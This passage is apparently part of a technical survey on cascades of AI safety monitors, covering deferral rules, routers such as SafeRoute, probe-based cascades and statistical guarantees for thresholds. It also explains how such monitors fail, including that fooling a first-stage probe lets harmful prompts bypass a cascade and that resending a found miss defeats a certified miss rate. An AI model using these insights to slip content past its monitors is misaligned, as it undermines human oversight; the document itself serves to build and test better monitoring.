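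The alternative, called post-hoc deferral in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026), is to train the classifier first and fit the deferral rule afterwards. Its weakness is that the classifier uses capacity on inputs that the expert will handle anyway. Mozannar and Sontag demonstrate this with artificial data in two groups, where the expert handles one group well and a simple classifier can't fit both. Joint training let the classifier fit the other group, and the combined system was 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average than one with separately trained parts. Joint training also helped when data was limited, reaching 70.1% accuracy on an image-recognition task with only 2,000 training images, compared with 62.3% for separate training.

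Joint training made little difference on the task closest to safety monitoring. Mozannar and Sontag used 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither, with a simulated expert whose accuracy depended on the tweet's dialect. In one version, the jointly trained system was right on 92.9% of tweets and the separately trained one on 92.4%, while a rule given the expert's accuracy for each dialect reached 93.2%.

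In the same experiment, the classifier's false-alarm rate was 0.226 higher on tweets in African-American English than on other tweets, while the difference for one simulated expert was only 0.03. When a separately trained rule combined the two, the difference rose to 0.449. An operator therefore has to measure error rates for each group of users on the whole cascade, because the combination can have a larger difference between groups than either part does.

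Most cascades of safety monitors use monitors that were trained separately, since operators often want to reuse existing ones that would be expensive to retrain. A weaker monitor trained jointly with a stronger one might also do badly if the stronger one were replaced or went offline.

### What the weaker monitor's uncertainty leaves out

The simplest deferral signal is the weaker monitor's confidence. According to Jitkrittum and colleagues, it often works remarkably well, and it is optimal whenever $p_1$ and $p_1-p_2$ rank inputs in the same order. They find that it can fail when the second model is a specialist that does well only on some inputs, when some labels are wrong, or when the inputs have changed since training. In their experiments on these cases, rules trained to estimate the difference between the two models did significantly better than confidence.

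A formula from Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, shows how much confidence can lose. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the overall accuracies of the weaker and stronger models. Let $A_1$ be the AUROC with which the weaker model's confidence separates its own right answers from its wrong ones, and $A_2$ the AUROC with which the same confidence score separates the stronger model's right answers from its wrong ones. Compared with deferring the same share of inputs at random, deferring the least confident ones raises accuracy, averaged over all possible shares, by

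$$\pi_1(1-\pi_1)\left(A_1-\tfrac12\right)-\pi_2(1-\pi_2)\left(A_2-\tfrac12\right).$$

Suppose the weaker monitor is right 85% of the time, the stronger one 92%, and $A_1$ is 0.8. If the weaker monitor's confidence score is unrelated to the stronger one's errors, $A_2$ is 0.5 and the gain is 3.8 percentage points. If the same inputs are hard for both, $A_2$ might also be 0.8, which would reduce the gain to 1.6 points. The score predicts the weaker monitor's mistakes equally well in both cases, but in the second, the stronger monitor also gets many of the forwarded inputs wrong.

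Bouchard tested cascades on factual questions, mathematics and coding, not on safety monitors. Forecasters that used embeddings of the question and answer worked better when they were trained to predict the benefit of the next model instead of the current model's correctness. On coding, for example, the improvement over the best single model at the same budget rose from 4.7 to 7.3 points. With token probabilities instead of embeddings, the change was at most 0.6 points. On one set of factual questions, a simple untrained measure of confidence beat every trained forecaster. So the benefit is the right thing to predict, but an operator has to check that a forecaster has enough information to predict it. Adding a third, fourth or fifth model didn't improve average accuracy on new questions in 118 of 135 comparisons, and it never added more than 0.43 points.

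### SafeRoute: predicting when a larger guard will help

*SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to two safety guards. The small guard, Llama-Guard-3-1B, runs on every input. A router then predicts whether the large guard, Llama-Guard-3-8B, would correct the small guard's verdict. In one example, someone asks for the quickest way to hide a body in the video game *Hitman*, and the chatbot gives tips for the game. The small guard flags the exchange as harmful, but the large guard correctly passes it.

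To build the training set, Lee and colleagues run both guards on labelled examples and give each example the label

$$t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the small guard is wrong and the large guard is right}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The router is a small neural network trained to predict $t$. It minimises the same loss as the logistic-regression assessor described earlier, with $t$ in place of the record of right and wrong verdicts. Its input is the small guard's final-layer activations at the last token, which the guard already computes for its own verdict. Because few examples have the label 1, Lee and colleagues add seven paraphrases of each example and balance the two labels in training. With the labels balanced, a router score of 0.5 means roughly that the large guard has an average chance of helping, which is well below 50%.

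Lee and colleagues measure performance with F1, the harmonic mean of the share of flagged items that are really harmful and the share of harmful items that the guard flags. On WildGuardMix, a test set of 1,689 exchanges, the small guard's F1 is 0.670 and the large guard's is 0.709. Perfect routing would reach 0.815 while using the large guard on only 5.27% of items. The published figures for the two guards and for perfect routing are enough to work out how their errors overlap:

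| | Harmful items | Harmless items |
|---|---|---|
| Both guards right | 153 | 1,303 |
| Only the large guard right | 22 | 67 |
| Only the small guard right | 34 | 15 |
| Both wrong | 73 | 22 |

The large guard corrects only 89 of the small guard's 184 errors, so even if a forecaster predicted every error and sent only those inputs to the large guard, more than half the calls would not correct anything. Of the 89 corrections in the table, 67 are of false alarms and 22 are of misses. Running the large guard on every input would add more misses than it corrects, raising the total from 95 to 107. Perfect routing would still leave 73 misses.

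SafeRoute gives a label of 0 both to the 49 items on which the large guard would replace a right verdict with a wrong one and to the items on which it would change nothing. Jitkrittum and colleagues propose a target that would give those 49 items a −1, which would train the router not to send them to the large guard.

A router that could predict $t=1$ with certainty would also show that the small guard was wrong, so it could reverse the small guard's verdict without calling the large guard. Calling the large guard is useful because real routers' predictions are uncertain.

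The trained router makes many errors. Its routing decisions had an average F1 of 0.505 across six test sets, where 1 would mean sending on exactly the items that the large guard corrects. Routing by the entropy of the small guard's verdict scored 0.346. Temperature scaling lowered this to 0.259 because it spread out the small guard's probabilities, which pushed more items past a fixed entropy threshold.

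Even so, the cascade performed about as well as the large guard. SafeRoute sent 19.7% of items to the large guard and averaged an F1 of 0.755 for detecting harm, compared with about 0.75 for the large guard alone, 0.74 for entropy routing and 0.67 for the small guard. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations, SafeRoute took 75 seconds, entropy routing took 94 and the large guard alone took 149.

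Nearly all of this improvement came from removing false alarms. On WildGuardMix, SafeRoute cut them from 89 to about 34, but misses rose from 95 to about 100. The miss rate depends heavily on the choice of second guard. On one set of prompts, the small guard missed 31% and the cascade with the large Llama guard missed 32%. When Lee and colleagues replaced the large Llama guard with Granite-Guardian-3-8B, which misses far less, the cascade's miss rate fell to 13%. An operator who mainly worries about misses should first check that the stronger monitor catches what the weaker one misses.

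Lee and colleagues also tried a router that used activations from ModernBERT, a separate text encoder, instead of the small guard's, but it overfitted severely. They suggest that an outside encoder can't capture what the small guard has and hasn't learned. This is one of the few direct tests of a text-based forecaster on safety monitors, and the result counts against forecasting from the text alone. However, it comes from a single training run with one encoder, which the researchers didn't fine-tune. The router also had a harder task than an ordinary assessor, because it had to find inputs on which one guard fails and another succeeds. Activations from the small guard's early layers did similarly badly, so the useful information seems to appear only after the guard has done much of its processing.

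Better routing didn't always improve the cascade's harm detection. Using activations from a slightly earlier layer raised the routing F1 from 0.505 to 0.566 but lowered the harm-detection F1 from 0.755 to 0.738, because the router sent only 10.8% of items to the stronger monitor. The routing F1 penalizes an unnecessary call to that monitor about as much as a missed correction, although the unnecessary call only wastes a little computation, while the missed correction leaves an error in place.

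(These are figures from a corrected version of the study. In the original, a formatting mistake affected about 70% of the router's training examples. The main conclusions survived the correction.)

### Forecasting the size of the benefit

SafeRoute's label is all or nothing. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, predict how much the second monitor would improve the score. They define the delegation value of an input $x$ with correct label $y$ as

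$$v(x,y)=P_2(y\mid x)-P_1(y\mid x),$$

where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the probabilities that the first and second monitors give to the correct label. If the first monitor gives the correct label 0.3 and the second gives it 0.9, the delegation value is 0.6. A negative value means that the second monitor would make the score worse. Jitkrittum and colleagues had proposed the same quantity as a training target for cascades in general.

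The first monitor is a probe on the activations of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, and runs on every input. A separate probe reads the same activations and forecasts $v$. The strong version of the second monitor is Gemma-3-27B. If the forecast exceeds a threshold, the system calls the second monitor and uses its score. A statistical test on held-out data sets the threshold so that the calls stay within a budget.

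The data comes from McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, who built monitors to detect conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. High stakes are not the same as harmful intent, but the monitors work in the same way. McKenzie and colleagues rank a batch of inputs by the probe's score, send those nearest the median to a language model, and average the two monitors' scores. Pona and colleagues compare their method with this one, and describe two inputs on which the methods disagree:

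| | MRI report on a wrist | Question about damaging someone's car |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | Low stakes | High stakes |
| First monitor | Low stakes (right) | Low stakes (wrong) |
| Second monitor | High stakes (wrong) | High stakes (right) |
| Delegation value | −0.95 | +1.00 |
| Median rule | Defers | Keeps |
| Delegation-value probe | Keeps | Defers |

The first monitor gave the wrist report a 0.051 probability of being high stakes, which most people would call confident. The median rule counted it as uncertain only because many other inputs in the batch had similar scores, so this example partly reflects a weakness in measuring uncertainty by distance from the median. The car question shows more clearly that uncertainty itself can fail as a signal, because the first monitor was confident and wrong.

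The delegation-value probe's forecasts are far from precise. Their rank correlation with the true delegation values was 0.33 for the strong second monitor, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is useless. The forecasts still helped the cascade outperform the median rule. With a budget of 35% of inputs, the cascade's AUROC was 4.0 points higher and its accuracy was 2.8 points higher. The advantage remained at low and moderate budgets when Pona and colleagues made both methods combine the scores in the same way.

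The advantage in this experiment may be larger than an operator would get, because Pona and colleagues trained the first monitor on synthetic conversations but trained the delegation-value probe on labelled examples from the same four datasets as the test. Training the first monitor on those examples could also have improved it. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the intended setting noticeably improved their probes.

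Some of the gain came from telling the datasets apart. At a 20% budget, the delegation-value probe sent the strong monitor 32% of the inputs from a dataset of potentially harmful chats, where that monitor helped most on average, and 7.5% of those from a tool-use dataset, where it helped least. The median rule did the reverse, sending 11% of the chats and 35% of the tool-use inputs. Within each of the four datasets, though, the inputs the probe chose had a higher average delegation value than the dataset as a whole, so the probe had also learned something about individual inputs.

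### When the second monitor is worse than the first

A larger or slower monitor isn't always better. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports that a small classifier that reads the text once performed about as well as a far larger guard that writes out its reasoning. An operator could easily build a cascade whose larger, slower stage performs no better than the stage before it.

Pona and colleagues tested an extreme case by using Llama-3.2-1B itself as the second monitor. Llama was less accurate overall than the probe on its activations, and its average delegation value was negative on all four datasets. The delegation-value probe still identified inputs on which Llama helped. At a 35% budget, the cascade's AUROC was 4.4 points higher than the median rule's, and its accuracy was 6.6 points higher.

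Most of the benefit comes from being able to stop calling the second monitor before the budget runs out. The median rule always uses its whole budget, so with a budget of 80% it calls the second monitor on 80% of inputs. The delegation-value system levelled off at about 35% of inputs, even when its budget allowed more. If a system has to call the second monitor on every input and use its score, it performs the same as the second monitor, even with a perfect ranking of inputs.

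The forecasts were also more accurate with the weak monitor, with a rank correlation of 0.57. This may be because the delegation-value probe reads the activations of the same model that serves as the second monitor. With Gemma, the probe has to use one model's activations to forecast the benefit of consulting another, and the correlation of 0.33 is an early measure of how well that works. However, a higher correlation can accompany a less accurate first monitor. With a different design for both probes, the correlation for Gemma rose to about 0.50, but the first monitor's accuracy was only 58.5%, compared with 72.8% in the main design. Its mistakes were probably easier to forecast because it made so many.

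### Cascades that rely on uncertainty

Deferring to a stronger monitor based on uncertainty alone can still save a lot of money. In the study by McKenzie and colleagues, the probe reads the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, which already processes the conversation, and it costs about a millionth as much as a language-model monitor. A cascade of the probe and a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model performed as well as that model alone, but ran it on only 40% of inputs. For monitors that were better than the probe, the cascade typically matched their performance at a half to a third of the cost. The cascade didn't beat the best monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, run on every input. Even monitors that were worse than the probe improved the combined result, but averaging two scores can do this even if the inputs are chosen at random.

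McKenzie and colleagues send the stronger monitor inputs from a band around the median probe score. They use the median because their probe's probabilities are poorly calibrated, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mark the point of greatest doubt. Their test sets are half high-stakes and half low-stakes, so the median is close to the boundary between the two. In live traffic, high-stakes conversations might be one in twenty. A good probe would rank most of them in the top tenth, and a band around the median would contain almost only ordinary conversations. The method also needs a whole batch of inputs to find the median, so it can't be applied to each message as it arrives.

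*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses two fixed thresholds instead. Its first monitor is a probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google's chatbot model. The system passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a second copy of Gemini with instructions to classify them. The probe runs on every prompt, and the system relies on the language model doing better where the probe is unsure but does not predict whether it will.

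Deferring about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either monitor alone. A cascade could also beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. Past the best point, however, more deferral raised the error. The reason is visible in the two monitors' separate results:

| Test set | Type of error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | Misses | 8.6% | 8.6% |
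| Attacks inside very long prompts | Misses | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several messages | Misses | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | Misses | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Harmless questions about security | False alarms | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Ordinary short prompts | False alarms | 0.7% | 0.3% |

Flash is better than the probe on some kinds of prompt but worse on known jailbreaks and harmless security questions, so deferring everything to Flash would lose the probe's advantage there. Jitkrittum and colleagues expect confidence to be a poor guide in this situation. A forecast of the difference between the two monitors might do better, but Kramár and colleagues don't use one. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because the error bars are wide and overlap at most points, and Kramár and colleagues found the best amount of deferral using the test data.

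Their measure of error gives the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the miss rate. Because attacks are very rare, each missed attack still counts far more than each false alarm. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, one missed attack counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms. An operator with a different mix of traffic would need different thresholds.

Cunningham and colleagues use a probe with a single threshold. The probe can only clear an input as harmless, and everything else goes to a large classifier that looks for requests about biological weapons. This cascade cut costs more than tenfold with little loss of performance. It sometimes did slightly better than the large classifier alone, because the probe had already cleared many harmless prompts that the classifier would have flagged. But a harmful prompt that the probe clears never reaches the classifier,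 so someone who can reliably fool the probe can get harmful prompts past the whole system.

### Hesitation as a signal

A single confidence score describes one moment. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *D²-Monitor*, take a series of scores from diffusion language models, which draft a whole reply at once and refine it over many steps. A simple probe judges whether the user's prompt is harmful at every step. Let $d_s$ be the distance between its score at step $s$ and the boundary between "safe" and "harmful". The system counts the steps at which the probe was close to the boundary:

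$$n_\tau=\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathbf 1\big[|d_s|<\tau\big].$$

If the count exceeds a limit, the input goes to a larger probe, which reads only the stretch of steps containing the hesitation. This decision therefore comes after the simple probe has run many times but before the larger probe has run.

The number of hesitant steps predicts the simple probe's failures well. The probe's F1 was 10 to 14 points lower on inputs with at least one hesitant step than on inputs with none, and about 30 points lower on inputs with the most hesitant steps than on those with the fewest.

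The count also picks out inputs on which the larger probe helps. When Liu and colleagues chose half of the inputs by closeness to the boundary, the larger probe was 12 to 14 points more accurate on them than the simple one. When they chose by the language model's uncertainty about its words instead, the difference was only about 7 points. So a signal from the first monitor can predict well how much a second one will help, without any information about the second. Their training method favors this result, because they trained the larger probe on inputs where the simple one was uncertain. Mozannar and Sontag do the reverse and adapt the weaker model to its partner.

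In tests on data similar to the training data, the cascade's F1 was 1.4 to 3.5 points higher than the best single probe's, and it used less compute on average. The method has a narrow range of use. Ordinary language models read a prompt only once before they reply, so they produce no such series of scores for it. With a diffusion model, the count is complete only after the model has worked through its steps.

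### Choosing before any monitor runs

In all of these systems, at least one monitor has processed the input before the forecast. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes a router that chooses a guard before any guard has run. It identifies the type of threat and sends the input to the guard that specializes in it, with the aim of improving the match rather than saving money. The router doesn't estimate how likely each guard is to be right, so it works like a table of failure rates by category, with one guard assigned to each category.

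Choosing a monitor before the first one runs would save little in most cascades. When the first monitor is a probe on activations that already exist, it takes almost no extra compute. SafeRoute could save more, because its small guard took 33 of the 75 seconds on ToxicChat. But a forecaster that worked from the text could skip the small guard only on inputs that would go to the large one. If those were a fifth of the total, it would save about 7 seconds, less than a tenth of the running time, before subtracting the time the forecaster itself takes. For cascades like these, a pre-run forecast is most useful when it is about the larger, second monitor, and it can then use activations from the first.

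## What statistical guarantees cover

A forecaster gives each message a score that predicts how reliable the monitor will be on it, and the operator has to decide how low that score can fall before a verdict needs a stronger monitor or a person. If the operator tries several thresholds on labelled messages and keeps the lowest one whose error rate looks acceptable, that threshold will often do worse on new messages, because its earlier result was partly luck. A statistical test can correct for this, and it can turn even a badly calibrated forecast into a rule with a guaranteed error rate.

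### Testing each threshold

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, give a general method. Suppose an operator runs a cascade of two filters and wants at most 20% of its final verdicts to be wrong. The operator labels 350 new messages, runs both filters on all of them, and follows five steps:

1. List some candidate thresholds for the forecast. Each one sends a different share of messages to the stronger filter.
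2. For each threshold, state a null hypothesis, which is that the cascade's true error rate with this threshold is above 20%.
3. Compute a p-value, the chance of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were exactly 20%.
4. Go through the thresholds in an order chosen before looking at these messages, usually starting with the most cautious. Stop at the first p-value above the failure allowance $\delta$, here 10%.
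5. Keep the thresholds that passed, which form the certified set, and use the cheapest of them.

With $k$ errors among $n$ messages and an error limit of $\alpha$, the p-value is

$$p=\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{n-i}.$$

The table shows how this might turn out.

| Sent to the stronger filter | Errors in 350 | Observed error rate | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 14.3% | 0.004 | Certified |
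| 45% | 55 | 15.7% | 0.024 | Certified |
| 30% | 63 | 18.0% | 0.19 | Not certified; stop |
| 15% | 58 | 16.6% | 0.06 | Never tested |

The third threshold fails even though its observed error rate is below the limit. A cascade with a true error rate of 20% would make 63 or fewer errors in about one sample in five, so the result is weak evidence that the true rate is lower. A threshold can have at most 59 errors, or 16.9%, and still pass.

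The fourth threshold would have passed on its own, but the operator has to stop before reaching it. The guarantee depends on this rule. To certify any threshold whose true error rate is too high, the operator must first certify the earliest such threshold in the order, and the chance of doing so is at most 10%. So with a probability of at least 90%, every certified threshold meets the limit, however many candidates there were. Without a fixed order, the operator would have to correct for the number of tests. With 100 candidates, the simplest correction requires a p-value of 0.001 or less, which allows only 47 errors instead of 59.

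The guarantee holds even if the forecast ranks messages badly, but the operator then has to send more of them to the stronger filter before a threshold passes. The method also works when the operator abstains instead of deferring. In that case $n$ is the number of verdicts accepted at each threshold, and very strict thresholds can fail because they accept too few messages to establish the guarantee.

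### The price of a guarantee

Pona and colleagues compared tested and untested thresholds for their cascade, in which a probe forecasts how much the stronger monitor would help. They set an error limit of 20% and a failure allowance of 10%, and repeated the experiment on 500 random data splits. The untested method used the same candidates and labelled examples, but accepted any threshold whose observed error rate was 20% or less.

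| | Tested | Untested |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that broke the limit | 5.6% | 43.6% |
| Trials that returned a rule | 66.0% | 99.2% |
| Inputs sent to the stronger monitor | 45.2% | 20.8% |
| Accuracy on new inputs | 82.3% | 80.3% |

(The last two rows average over the trials that returned a rule.)

The untested method failed so often because it chose the threshold that called the stronger monitor least often while appearing to meet the 20% error limit. Such a threshold tends to have a true error rate close to 20%, so it is roughly as likely to exceed the limit on new inputs as to meet it. The tested method required a margin below the limit. On about 555 test examples, a threshold could make at most 98 errors (17.7%) and still pass. Meeting this requirement meant calling the stronger monitor more than twice as often, and in a third of the trials no threshold passed.

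The 5.6% failure rate counts trials that returned no rule as successes. Among trials that returned one, about 8.5% broke the limit. The guarantee limits how often the method returns a bad rule across all trials, but not the share of returned rules that are bad. If good rules are hard to find, few rules will pass, and a large share of those may have passed by luck.

A question-answering experiment in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) may show this happening. It set a 5% error limit for seven language models on two sets of questions. OpenChat-3.5 was wrong on 18% of the multiple-choice questions. The paper's algorithm found a threshold for it in all 100 random splits, and the model answered about 66% of the questions. Vicuna-13B was wrong on 35%, and the algorithm found a threshold in only 14 splits. In those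 14, the model's error rate averaged 5.5%, above the limit. Part of the excess may arise because the algorithm tries every threshold and keeps the loosest one that passes, without the correction that the paper's proof requires.

An operator can use the same test to cap spending. The null hypothesis is that a threshold sends more than, say, 30% of inputs to the stronger monitor. Testing this needs no labels because the operator only counts calls. In Pona and colleagues' trials with a 30% cap and the larger monitor, the simplest version of the test exceeded the cap 8.6% of the time, close to the 10% allowed.

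### Judges that abstain or escalate

Researchers have applied these tests most often to language models that judge the quality of text, where the aim is to agree with people. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, had models choose the better of two summaries. Mistral-7B judged each pair first. If it wasn't confident enough, the pair went to GPT-3.5, and if GPT-3.5 wasn't either, to GPT-4. If GPT-4 also wasn't confident enough, the system abstained. Jung and colleagues set the thresholds using 500 labelled pairs, a target of 90% agreement with the majority of human annotators, and a failure allowance of 10%.

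Over 1,000 random splits, the cascade met the target in 90.8% of runs and judged 55.7% of pairs. GPT-4 alone, with an untested threshold, judged slightly more pairs (57.7%) but met the target in only 47.5% of runs. GPT-4 made fewer than half of the cascade's judgements, so testing and escalation together met the target more often while using the expensive model less.

The confidence score affected how many pairs the system could judge. Jung and colleagues prompted each judge five times, each time with examples of a different annotator's choices, and averaged the probabilities. Disagreement among these simulated annotators lowered the confidence. For GPT-4 on summaries, the method cut calibration error from 0.196 to 0.039, but AUROC rose only from 0.731 to 0.755. *SCOPE* (2026) takes a similar approach, with a score designed to remove a judge's bias when it compares two answers.

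### Conformal prediction

Another kind of guarantee applies to a set of possible answers instead of a single one. Conformal prediction turns the output of any predictive system into a set just large enough to contain the correct answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%.

Suppose a judge rates summaries from 1 to 5, and people have rated 99 of the same summaries. For each summary, the operator records the gap between the judge's rating and the human one, then sorts the gaps and takes the 90th smallest. If that gap is 1 and the judge gives a new summary a 4, the prediction set is 3, 4 and 5. In general, with $n$ calibration items, the operator takes the gap at position

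$$\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil.$$

The reasoning is short. If the new summary comes from the same source as the other 99, its gap is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. So it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99, in which case the set contains the human rating. (This literature calls that chance "coverage", which is not the share of inputs accepted.)

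For a safety monitor, the prediction set could contain "safe", "harmful" or both, and an operator could send a message to a person whenever its set contains both. This doesn't guarantee a low error rate among the remaining verdicts. If 600 of 1,000 messages get both labels, those 600 sets always contain the correct label. The other 400 verdicts could then include 100 wrong ones, an error rate of 25%, and the sets would still contain the correct label for 90% of all messages. An operator who wants to limit errors among accepted verdicts should test that error rate directly.

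*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches for judges that must pick the best of ten answers. Conformal prediction first produces a shortlist that contains people's favourite at least 90% of the time. A tested threshold then determines whether the judge picks one answer from the shortlist or abstains. When the shortlist contains the favourite, the error rate is at most 10%. The combined target is therefore $0.9\times0.9=81\%$ agreement. On summaries, five cascades built this way met the target in 91% to 94% of random splits, compared with 64% to 68% for cascades without the shortlist. The five cascades judged 74% to 81% of items, and in those with three models, the largest model made fewer than 30% of the judgements.

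Li and colleagues blame those failures on confidence scores that stop rising steadily with agreement when there are many answers to choose from. This explanation is doubtful. Angelopoulos and colleagues' proof shows that a poorly ordered score makes a fixed-order test stop early, so the system judges fewer items, but doesn't make certified thresholds fail more often than allowed. The failures more likely came from how Li and colleagues ran the simpler version, or partly from noise in the limited test data. Their combined guarantee does need the extra assumption that the favourite is at least as likely to be on the shortlist when the judge is confident.

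Some prediction sets are too wide to be useful. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared several conformal methods on ratings from 1 to 5. With GPT-4o mini as the judge and a target of containing the human rating 90% of the time, one standard method gave intervals 1.15 points wide for the consistency of summaries, but 3.53 points wide, out of a possible 4, for answers to a set of reasoning questions. On the reasoning sets, which have only about 200 items each, another method's intervals contained the human rating 69% to 79% of the time. The theory guarantees at least 90% on average over random splits, so a shortfall this large probably reflects how the method was implemented.

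### Does a wide set mean an unreliable verdict?

If harder items get wider sets, the width could forecast reliability on each item. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, tested this with four judges that rated summaries for relevance, coherence, fluency and consistency. Across all ratings, the rank correlation between set width and the size of the judge's error was 0.576.

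Within each criterion the correlation was much lower, at 0.34 for consistency, 0.16 for coherence, 0.15 for fluency and −0.01 for relevance. So width mostly shows which criteria judges do well or badly on, much as a table of failure rates by criterion would.

In each split of the data, Gupta and Kumar use one maximum gap for each combination of judge and criterion, and each set contains every value within that gap of the judge's rating. The sets for a given combination therefore differ in width only because the scale ends at 1 and 5. With a gap of 2, a rating of 3 gives all five values, while a rating of 5 gives only 3, 4 and 5. The width thus provides no information about the summary beyond the judge's rating. Gupta and Kumar also found that different judges often gave wide sets to the same summaries, and took this as evidence that width measures difficulty, but judges that give similar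 ratings would produce the same pattern. A method that adapts the gap to each item could do better, but it would first need a forecast of the judge's error on that item.

### An average over inputs

The guarantees above apply to average error rates. In the worked example, the threshold with 55 errors in 350 messages passed the test. Suppose 250 of those messages were small talk, with 15 errors, and 100 were coded slang, with 40. The filter would be wrong on 6% of the small talk and 40% of the slang, and the 20% guarantee would still be valid.

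*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of the patients under 25. A patient would want a guarantee that holds for people exactly like them. Earlier proofs, which the paper restates, show that without assumptions about the data, a method that guaranteed 95% for every individual input would have to give intervals of infinite average length when inputs vary continuously. This is because the calibration data almost never contains the exact input in question, and that input could behave differently from all its neighbours.

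Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, that the guarantee hold for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to meet it is to demand 99.5% coverage overall instead of 95%. Even if every error fell in one such group, the error rate there would be at most $0.5\%/0.1=5\%$. They prove that no method can do much better, so the prediction sets have to be very wide.

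*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) gives the result closest to forecasting a monitor's errors. It concerns intervals for a probability, such as the chance that a monitor's verdict on a given message is wrong. Suppose a monitor has a 20% chance of error on every message. Any method that guarantees, without assumptions, that its intervals will include the true chance 90% of the time must give intervals at least 0.75 wide on average, however much data it has. If no message appears twice, the same data could have come from a monitor that is always wrong on a scattered fifth of messages and always right on the rest. That monitor's chance of error on each message is either 0 or 1, so an interval that meets the guarantee usually has to reach 0 or 1.

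Assessors and probes assume that similar inputs have similar chances of error, and their forecasts for single inputs can still be accurate when that is true. Their accuracy on a particular message depends on that assumption, so it can't be guaranteed without assumptions.

An operator can still get guarantees for a few groups chosen in advance. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to enforce several limits at once by taking the largest p-value, so that a threshold passes only if it meets every limit. Smaller groups need wider margins. With a 20% limit and a 10% failure allowance, a group of 100 messages can have at most 14 errors, and a group of 20 at most one.

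A monitor's error rate on harmful messages is its miss rate. To certify a miss rate of at most 5%, the operator needs to test the monitor on 45 harmful messages without a miss, because a monitor with a 5% miss rate would catch all 45 with probability $0.95^{45}$, just under 10%. If the monitor misses one, the number needed rises to 77. If one message in twenty is harmful, finding 45 takes about 900 labelled messages. Certifying a 1% limit takes 230 harmful messages without a miss, or about 4,600 labelled messages in all. Adding harmful examples from elsewhere requires less labelling, but they have to resemble the harmful messages in real traffic.

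### When the inputs are no longer a random sample

All these guarantees assume that the calibration items and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probabilities. This holds for random samples from the same stream of messages, but it may not hold if the calibration sample is from last year and the new messages are from today. If slang rose to 70% of the messages in the example, the certified filter's error rate would be 29.8%, well over the limit.

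The experiments described here can't reveal this problem because each one splits a dataset at random into calibration and test items, which makes the two exchangeable by design. The results show that the tests work when exchangeability holds. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a change of topic or prompt wording could weaken their bounds, and they recommend calibrating on data from the intended setting.

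A person who chooses messages to get past the filter breaks the assumption in a way that fresh calibration data may not fix. Suppose the operator has certified a miss rate of at most 5%, and the true rate is exactly 5%. Someone who tries 45 different harmful messages, with no special skill, has about a 90% chance of getting at least one through. The guarantee still holds at that point. But the person can then keep resending the successful message, and if the filter always gives the same verdict on it, the miss rate on those repeats is 100%.

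## Forecasters for new monitors and new kinds of input

An assessor or probe learns from a record of one chat filter's verdicts, so it goes out of date when the operator replaces that filter. Building a record for the new filter takes thousands of labelled messages, and the developers may release another version before it is finished. A similar problem arises when the traffic changes, for example because the service opens in a new country. But the operator may still have useful records, such as a dozen older filters' results on the same messages, or the current filter's results on other kinds of message.

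### Learning from other monitors

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, means training one model on many related tasks so that it needs only a little data for the next one. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra et al., 2024) traces the framework to Schmidhuber (1987) and Thrun (1998). Meta-learning assumes that the tasks share some structure. The model identifies the new task from a few examples, called a context set. For a forecaster, each task is one monitor, and the context set could be 100 labelled messages that the operator has run through the new monitor.

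Meta-learning also grew partly out of algorithm selection, a problem that the computer scientist John Rice formulated in 1976. The aim is to use measurable features of a problem to choose the algorithm that will do best on it, without running them all. This requires a record of how each algorithm did on earlier problems. Choosing which of several guards should read a message is an algorithm selection problem.

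### Three sources of failure

A monitor can fail on an item because the item is hard for every monitor, because the monitor is weak on everything, or because this monitor has trouble with this item in particular. Let $p_{ij}$ be the chance that monitor $j$ is right on item $i$. Then

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=a_j-d_i+s_{ij},$$

where $a_j$ is the monitor's ability, $d_i$ is the item's difficulty, and $s_{ij}$ is whatever is specific to the pair. Without the last term, this is the Rasch model from educational testing.

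Suppose a filter has an ability of 3. It is right on 95% of messages with a difficulty of 0 and on 73% of coded slang with a difficulty of 2. A weaker filter with an ability of 2 is right on 88% of the first group and 50% of the second. If its developers had trained it on slang, so that $s_{ij}=1.5$ for the slang messages, it would be right on 82% of them.

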